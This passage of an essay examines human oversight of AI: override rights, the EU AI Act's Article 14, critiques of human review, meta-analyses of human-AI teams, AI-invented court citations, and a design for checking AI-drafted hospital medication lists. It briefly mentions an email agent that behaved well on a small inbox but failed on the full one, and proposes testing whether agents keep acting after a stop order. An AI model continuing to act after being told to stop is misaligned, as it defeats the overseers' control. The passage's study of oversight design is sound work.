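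Some regulatory guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the human reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. This gives an organisation a reason to want more disagreement, whether or not the algorithm is wrong. An override rate, high or low, is therefore poor evidence of good oversight unless someone checks which overrides were right.

### Override rights can raise acceptance

Being able to override a system also affects whether people use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) examines people's reluctance to rely on algorithms they know to be imperfect, even when the algorithms do better than people.

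In the first of three experiments, 288 participants predicted how 20 real students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. They could use a statistical model, but they knew its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to use either the model's predictions unchanged or their own. A second group could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles if they chose the model, and a third could change 10 of the 20 predictions by any amount. A fourth saw all the predictions and could use them however they liked.

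Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were considerably more likely to choose a model when they could modify its predictions, and that they predicted more accurately as a result. In the second experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. The researchers conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more control. In the third experiment, people who could make adjustments were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model predicted better than they did.

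Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Again, more people used the model if they could adjust it. Showing people how the model worked raised use only slightly, and the difference was not significant.

In both studies, the limited adjustment was smaller than the model's average error. Participants could move a prediction by 10 percentiles when the model was off by an average of 17.5, or by 50 bicycles when it was off by an average of 80. Having this control still made them more willing to accept the model, even though it was too weak to correct a typical error. A company that wants customers to accept its system could therefore get much of the same effect with a token override.

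More acceptance means that more of the system's errors take effect unless people also catch more of them. Suppose people use 40 of every 100 outputs when they can't change them and 80 when they can, and 10% of the outputs are seriously wrong. The number of wrong outputs in use then rises from four to eight, unless people correct at least half of them. If use rises from a share *u*₀ to a share *u*₁, and nobody corrected errors before, the share of errors that people correct has to exceed

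1 − *u*₀/*u*₁

for fewer of the system's errors to get through than before. But people who reject the system make mistakes of their own. In the maths-test experiment, greater acceptance improved the results because the model was better than the participants. The danger is greatest when a system looks more reliable than it is.

Neither experiment used a generative system. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules had a high approval rate, which is consistent with the idea that a sense of control makes people more accepting but does not establish it. Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same AI drafts, some with planted errors, and varying only whether people could edit them. They would count how many drafts people used and how many errors they left in.

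### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes several of the conditions for control into legal requirements. It covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, so a general-purpose email agent like Yue's would probably fall outside it. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

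- Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The list covers noticing, judging and enforcement fairly well. The requirement for a safe state is useful for agents because stopping a task abruptly can leave things worse than finishing it or never starting it. For the mailing list, a safe stop would presumably mean halting between letters and recording which patients had received one.

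Article 14 does not explicitly require that overseers have enough time, or protect them from penalties for overriding. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring the organisation that uses the system to give its overseers competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues also criticise Article 14's list of requirements for mixing very concrete demands, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding the system's limitations. The list also leaves out understanding the system's input. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since studies that Green cites found that the bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

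As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

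Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore install a high-risk system shortly before the deadline and run it for years without meeting Article 14, if its design did not change significantly.

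### Green's objection and the replies

Green thinks rules of this kind can do harm. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and objected that they rely on people to correct the algorithms' mistakes, when most of the evidence suggests people can't. The promise of oversight makes a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, the person operating it is blamed, despite having had little say in its design or purchase.

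One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same sentence without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, since a score that never changes a sentence is useless. If the score does change sentences, it needs to be good enough for that purpose, and the judge's discretion does not guarantee that it is.

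After a false facial recognition match led police in Detroit to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. He had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but the department's leaders had chosen to use such a system.

Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government use of AI.

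Sterz and colleagues reply that oversight can work under the right conditions, and that the sensible response to Green's evidence is to specify them. They propose four:

- **Causal power:** The overseer can change the system's behaviour or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** She knows enough about the situation, including what her interventions would do.
- **Self-control:** She can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires her to be alert and free to act.
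- **Fitting intentions:** She wants to reduce the risks.

On their account, a person who has the first three is morally responsible for the outcome, and oversight is effective when she also has fitting intentions. This partly answers Green's point about blame. An overseer whose stop button doesn't work, or who has ten seconds to read a ten-page draft, lacks the power or knowledge that responsibility requires. The organisation that put her in that position may be responsible instead.

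People also seem to feel less responsible when they have no meaningful choice. In a drone-oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash than those who had such a choice. An employer or a court may still blame someone who had no such choice.

The four conditions define effective oversight but do not show that ordinary workplaces can achieve it. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because that varies with context. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and research on job design to develop the conditions into guidance for interface designers. It recommends, for example, making the work satisfying enough to encourage the right intentions. That seems sensible, but it would take a trial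 to show that overseers with better-designed jobs catch more errors.

Part of Green's objection holds even if overseers are excellent. Accurate oversight of a surveillance system that violates people's rights would make the system work better and make it harder to oppose. Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness in terms of reducing risk and do not try to settle which systems should exist.

Green proposes that agencies justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get approval through public review before using the algorithm. Sterz's conditions could tell an agency what that evidence should cover. To test causal power, the agency could order the agent to stop at random moments during realistic work and count how many more actions it takes. The tests would need to be as large as the real task, because Yue's agent behaved well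 on the small inbox and failed on the full one.

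## What carries over to settings where errors are costly

Like Yue's agent, a finding about interaction design can hold up in an easy setting and fail in a harder one. A common inference is that an interface which keeps people engaged in writing or design will also keep them in effective control of a diagnosis, a legal brief or a decision to prosecute. It depends on three premises:

1. The interface gets people to contribute more of their own thinking.
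2. People who contribute more notice more of the system's errors.
3. People who notice an error can correct it before it does harm.

Experiments on creative work mostly test the first premise. Maier and colleagues, for example, planted no errors for people to find. Li and colleagues examined how people organised a conversation in Contextify, what they thought of the AI's initiative, and how much control they felt. These measures suit a chat tool, but Yan's experiment showed that people's sense of control is weak evidence that they have control.

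### How the work differs

Some of the measures mean something different in a hospital. A design team benefits from a variety of ideas, but it would be worrying if ten doctors prescribed ten different doses for the same patient. A sense of ownership can also do harm if it makes a doctor defend her first diagnosis.

Bad output matters less in creative work because people can discard it. A team with 12 ideas may need only one good one. If each idea has a 10% chance of being excellent, the chance that at least one is excellent is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, so a model that is rarely excellent can still be useful for brainstorming. But a patient who takes 12 drugs needs all 12 entries on the medication list to be right. If each entry has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that the whole list is right is only 0.98¹², or 78%. (Both calculations assume that the items are independent.) Offering people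 more alternatives helps them find a good idea but does little to make every entry on a medication list correct.

The third premise is also weaker outside creative work. A writer can restore an earlier draft, but a patient who has taken the wrong tablet can't undo that. Clinicians and lawyers also have less time per item than most participants in a writing experiment.

Expertise and accountability should help, but they are clearly not enough. A doctor knows more about medicine than most volunteers know about product design, and she could lose her licence, yet Biro's physicians missed most of the planted errors. Many sent the flawed drafts unedited, much as most of Maier's model-led participants accepted the rewrite without elaborating on it. The tendency to accept polished text seems to carry over to medicine more reliably than the remedies for it.

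### Two meta-analyses

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples.

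| Results included | People with AI, against the better of the two alone |
| --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from fixed options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (open-ended content) | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Tasks where people alone beat the AI alone | +0.46 |
| Tasks where the AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as in most human oversight.

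The contrast between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant, and it seems to support using AI as a partner in creative work and being wary of it in medicine. But only 34 of the results came from creation tasks, and who was better alone predicted the outcome much more strongly than the type of task did. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks:

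| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule good advice.

These experiments predate current models and mostly used AI that was not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers. The pattern was similar. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

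The second figure comes from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the human-AI combination, because its standard is whichever of the human or the AI scored higher alone in each experiment. Picking the higher score after the results are known probably favors the one that was a little lucky.

The update adds two findings that matter for design. First, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. Second, the AI's lead over people was larger in decision tasks than in creation tasks, where the two performed about equally. The original difference between decision and creation tasks may therefore partly reflect whether people or the AI performed better. Both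 findings are exploratory, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

A hospital letter is open-ended writing, but it contains many decisions. Whether a doctor improves an AI's draft probably depends more on which of them is better at each decision than on whether the letter is classed as writing or decision-making.

Despite the average loss, there have been some successes in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI. The trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether radiologists with AI did better than AI alone would have. The review found no comparable gain in open-ended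 diagnosis, but it based that conclusion only on the trial by Goh and colleagues, and Everett's later trial did find one.

Pooling opinions may work better than having one person review one system. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarises a study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined several people with several AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different errors. That advantage would shrink if the doctors saw the models' answers first, or if the models saw the doctors' answers first.

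### Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers already have the authority that many oversight proposals would give users. A lawyer can change any word of a brief, signs it herself, and has a duty to check it, but invented citations still end up in court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six judgments ChatGPT had made up. They stood by the citations when challenged, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

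Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has identified 2,334 legal cases involving material that AI made up (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 confirmed and suspected cases in Britain by October.

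These counts are not error rates. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Nobody knows how many sound filings involved AI, either. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

The numbers have fallen this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. If he is right, the fall is good news for clients but does not show that lawyers check more carefully, because fewer bad drafts would lower the count even if lawyers caught the same share of errors.

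The explanation is also open to some doubt. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that legal hallucination rates did not fall consistently from one GPT model to the next. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which specialised legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

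Hicks lists four kinds of mistake and what catches each:

| Mistake | What catches it |
| --- | --- |
| The cited case does not exist | A free lookup in a database of judgments |
| The case exists but does not support the point | Reading the case |
| A later court overturned the case or set it aside | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated each judgment |
| The argument concedes too much or omits a strong point | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

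Software can do all of the first check and much of the third. The last check looks for the legal equivalent of a warning missing from a doctor's letter. If models stop inventing cases, most of the remaining errors will be ones that take a lawyer time to find.

A High Court ruling in London on 29 October 2026 shows how an error can get past several people. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) and *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describe the events. In April, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) recorded her decision to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. The record cited a nonexistent judgment, *R v J*, three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later.

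The error remained in the record for more than five months. The boy's lawyers found the false citation about a week after the CPS disclosed the record to them on 7 October. The prosecutor then said she had meant a different case. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error did not affect the outcome. They did not say how the citation arose. The *Guardian* reported that it understood the source to be an AI summary in an internet search, and the CPS told the newspaper that its AI policy requires human checks for accuracy.

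Correcting a filing does not guarantee that anyone has checked it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants pointed out invented quotations in a brief. The other side's lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version the next day. The new version removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases.

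Lawyers can also be responsible for a court filing they had little time to check. In another Delaware case, a federal judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-invented authorities but fined only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, took responsibility for the filing's errors but said he had received it at the last minute. Sparing him seems fair, but a last-minute check did not protect the client or the court.

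### Planted errors, rotation and separate reviewers

Designers could also borrow from settings where people already monitor dangerous systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* draws on such work and proposes three measures that do not depend on reviewers noticing their fatigue. It is a position paper and does not test these measures.

An organisation plants known errors in some of the AI's output and records whether the reviewer catches them. A miss can trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Without planted errors, an organisation can hardly measure the catch rate, because serious errors are rare and those that every reviewer misses go unrecorded.

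Researchers have used planted errors to measure how well people review, as Biro did with physicians. Those experiments do not show whether routinely planting errors makes reviewers more careful. Reviewers might stay alert because they expect a test, or learn to look only for the kinds of error the tests contain.

The measurement also requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. Narrowing that range to about 10 points either way takes roughly 80 planted errors. This is feasible for a department but slow for one person, and a manager who punished somebody for missing three errors in a month would be punishing them for a result that was mostly due to chance. The position paper also warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance.

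**Rotation** moves reviewers between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. The second version is meant to preserve the skills they need to judge the AI's work, and there is some evidence that those skills decline with routine AI use. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study in which doctors who had begun using AI routinely in colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so other changes may explain the drop. It also did not test whether regular unassisted work would prevent the drop. When reviewers move between patients, the replacement knows less about each case.

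**Role separation.** The reviewer should not benefit when the output passes. Courts provide an unplanned example, since the opposing side gains from finding errors. Opponents found the false material in both the CPS case and *Leiske v. Kidd*. A federal judge in New York sanctioned a lawyer for invented citations, which ended the case, and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

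These cases cannot show how often opponents miss errors, because unnoticed errors do not produce rulings. They also don't separate the effect of an opponent's motive from the effect of having a second reader. But the Chief Crown Prosecutor was a second reader too, and that review did not catch the false citation.

The paper also recommends that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's. Researchers have tested this one directly, with mixed results.

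### A hospital discharge medication list

Suppose the man with the dizziness falls and spends four days in hospital. Before he goes home, a doctor has to give him a list of what to take. An AI system drafts it from his records and makes three mistakes:

| Drug | Before admission | In hospital | AI's draft for home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood-pressure tablet | Daily | Stopped, as a possible cause of the dizziness | Daily |
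| Blood thinner | Twice daily | Paused for a procedure, to restart at home | *Missing* |
| Sleeping tablet | Not taken | Nightly, for the ward only | Nightly |
| Cholesterol tablet | Daily | Daily | Daily |

The draft restarts a drug that may have caused his fall, leaves out one that protects him from a stroke, and continues a sedative he no longer needs. It would still look like a normal typed list of three common drugs.

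The software should begin by collecting the first three columns, which involves no recommendation. For each drug the hospital started, stopped, paused or changed, the doctor then records her own decision before seeing the AI's draft. For unchanged drugs, such as the cholesterol tablet, the AI can propose a decision first.

The software should generate its draft in a separate call that doesn't include her decisions, so that the model can't anchor on them, as it seems to have done in Everett's trial. The software can then highlight where the draft and her decisions disagree. The 2026 meta-analysis gives some support for dividing the work, though it did not test this division.

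Everett's results slightly favour showing the AI's output first for average accuracy, but the doctor's job here is to catch the AI's errors. She is more likely to remember the blood thinner if she hasn't just read a list that omits it. Limiting this step to three drugs keeps it short. Everett tested diagnosis, so applying the results to medication lists is an extrapolation.

The doctor's screen should have a row for every drug that appears in any of the records, even if the draft omits it. The missing blood thinner then appears as an empty cell, which is much easier to notice than an absent line. Each change should come with its reason and a link to the note that explains it.

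The closest evidence comes from Hossain's experiment, in which people approved fewer of an agent's unsafe requests when they saw the original instruction and the consequences. Clinicians who see mostly correct lists may pay less attention than those volunteers did.

The table still can't show a drug that isn't in any of the records, such as a painkiller the patient buys himself. Somebody has to ask him, and the screen should include a space for his answer.

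**What needs sign-off.** The software may prepare the draft without a request because an unwanted draft does little harm, but it should not send the list unasked under Horvitz's rule. The doctor signs the whole list and separately confirms each of the three changed drugs. The software should not preselect an answer for these, since people tend to accept preselected answers. She does not need to confirm the cholesterol tablet separately. Confirming every drug would probably use up attention she needs for the blood thinner, although Turan's simulation is only weak support for this.

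A pharmacist should then check the changed drugs. Ideally, she would be under no pressure to free the bed and would see the patient's records before the doctor's choices. The court cases suggest that a reviewer with a separate motive finds more, but opposing lawyers are looking for a way to win, so this is weak evidence about pharmacists. The hospital could test it by randomly assigning some lists to the second check and counting the errors that remain.

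Until the patient leaves the hospital, the doctor can correct everything except doses the patient has already taken. The software should therefore wait until she and the pharmacist have finished the medication list before sending it to his pharmacy and family doctor. After that, a correction requires sending a new list to everyone who received the old one and phoning the patient, who may still be following the printed copy at home. The hospital should decide in advance who makes that call.

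The evidence for provisional changes comes from Zhong's tests on computer files, where the agent could restore what it had deleted. With medication, undoing is a last resort, because even a prompt call can't restore the doses to a patient who has missed a week of blood thinner. A routine call the day after discharge would mainly limit how long an error lasts.

The hospital could test whether this works by planting errors in about 80 drafts across the department. The software would have to remove any planted errors the reviewers missed before the list reached a patient or a pharmacy, and tell the reviewers afterwards.

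Doctors should also write a random sample of lists without the AI, to stay in practice and provide a baseline. Pharmacists who don't know which lists involved the AI could then count the serious errors in both groups. If the AI-assisted lists contain more serious errors, the hospital should turn off the drafts, however much time they save.
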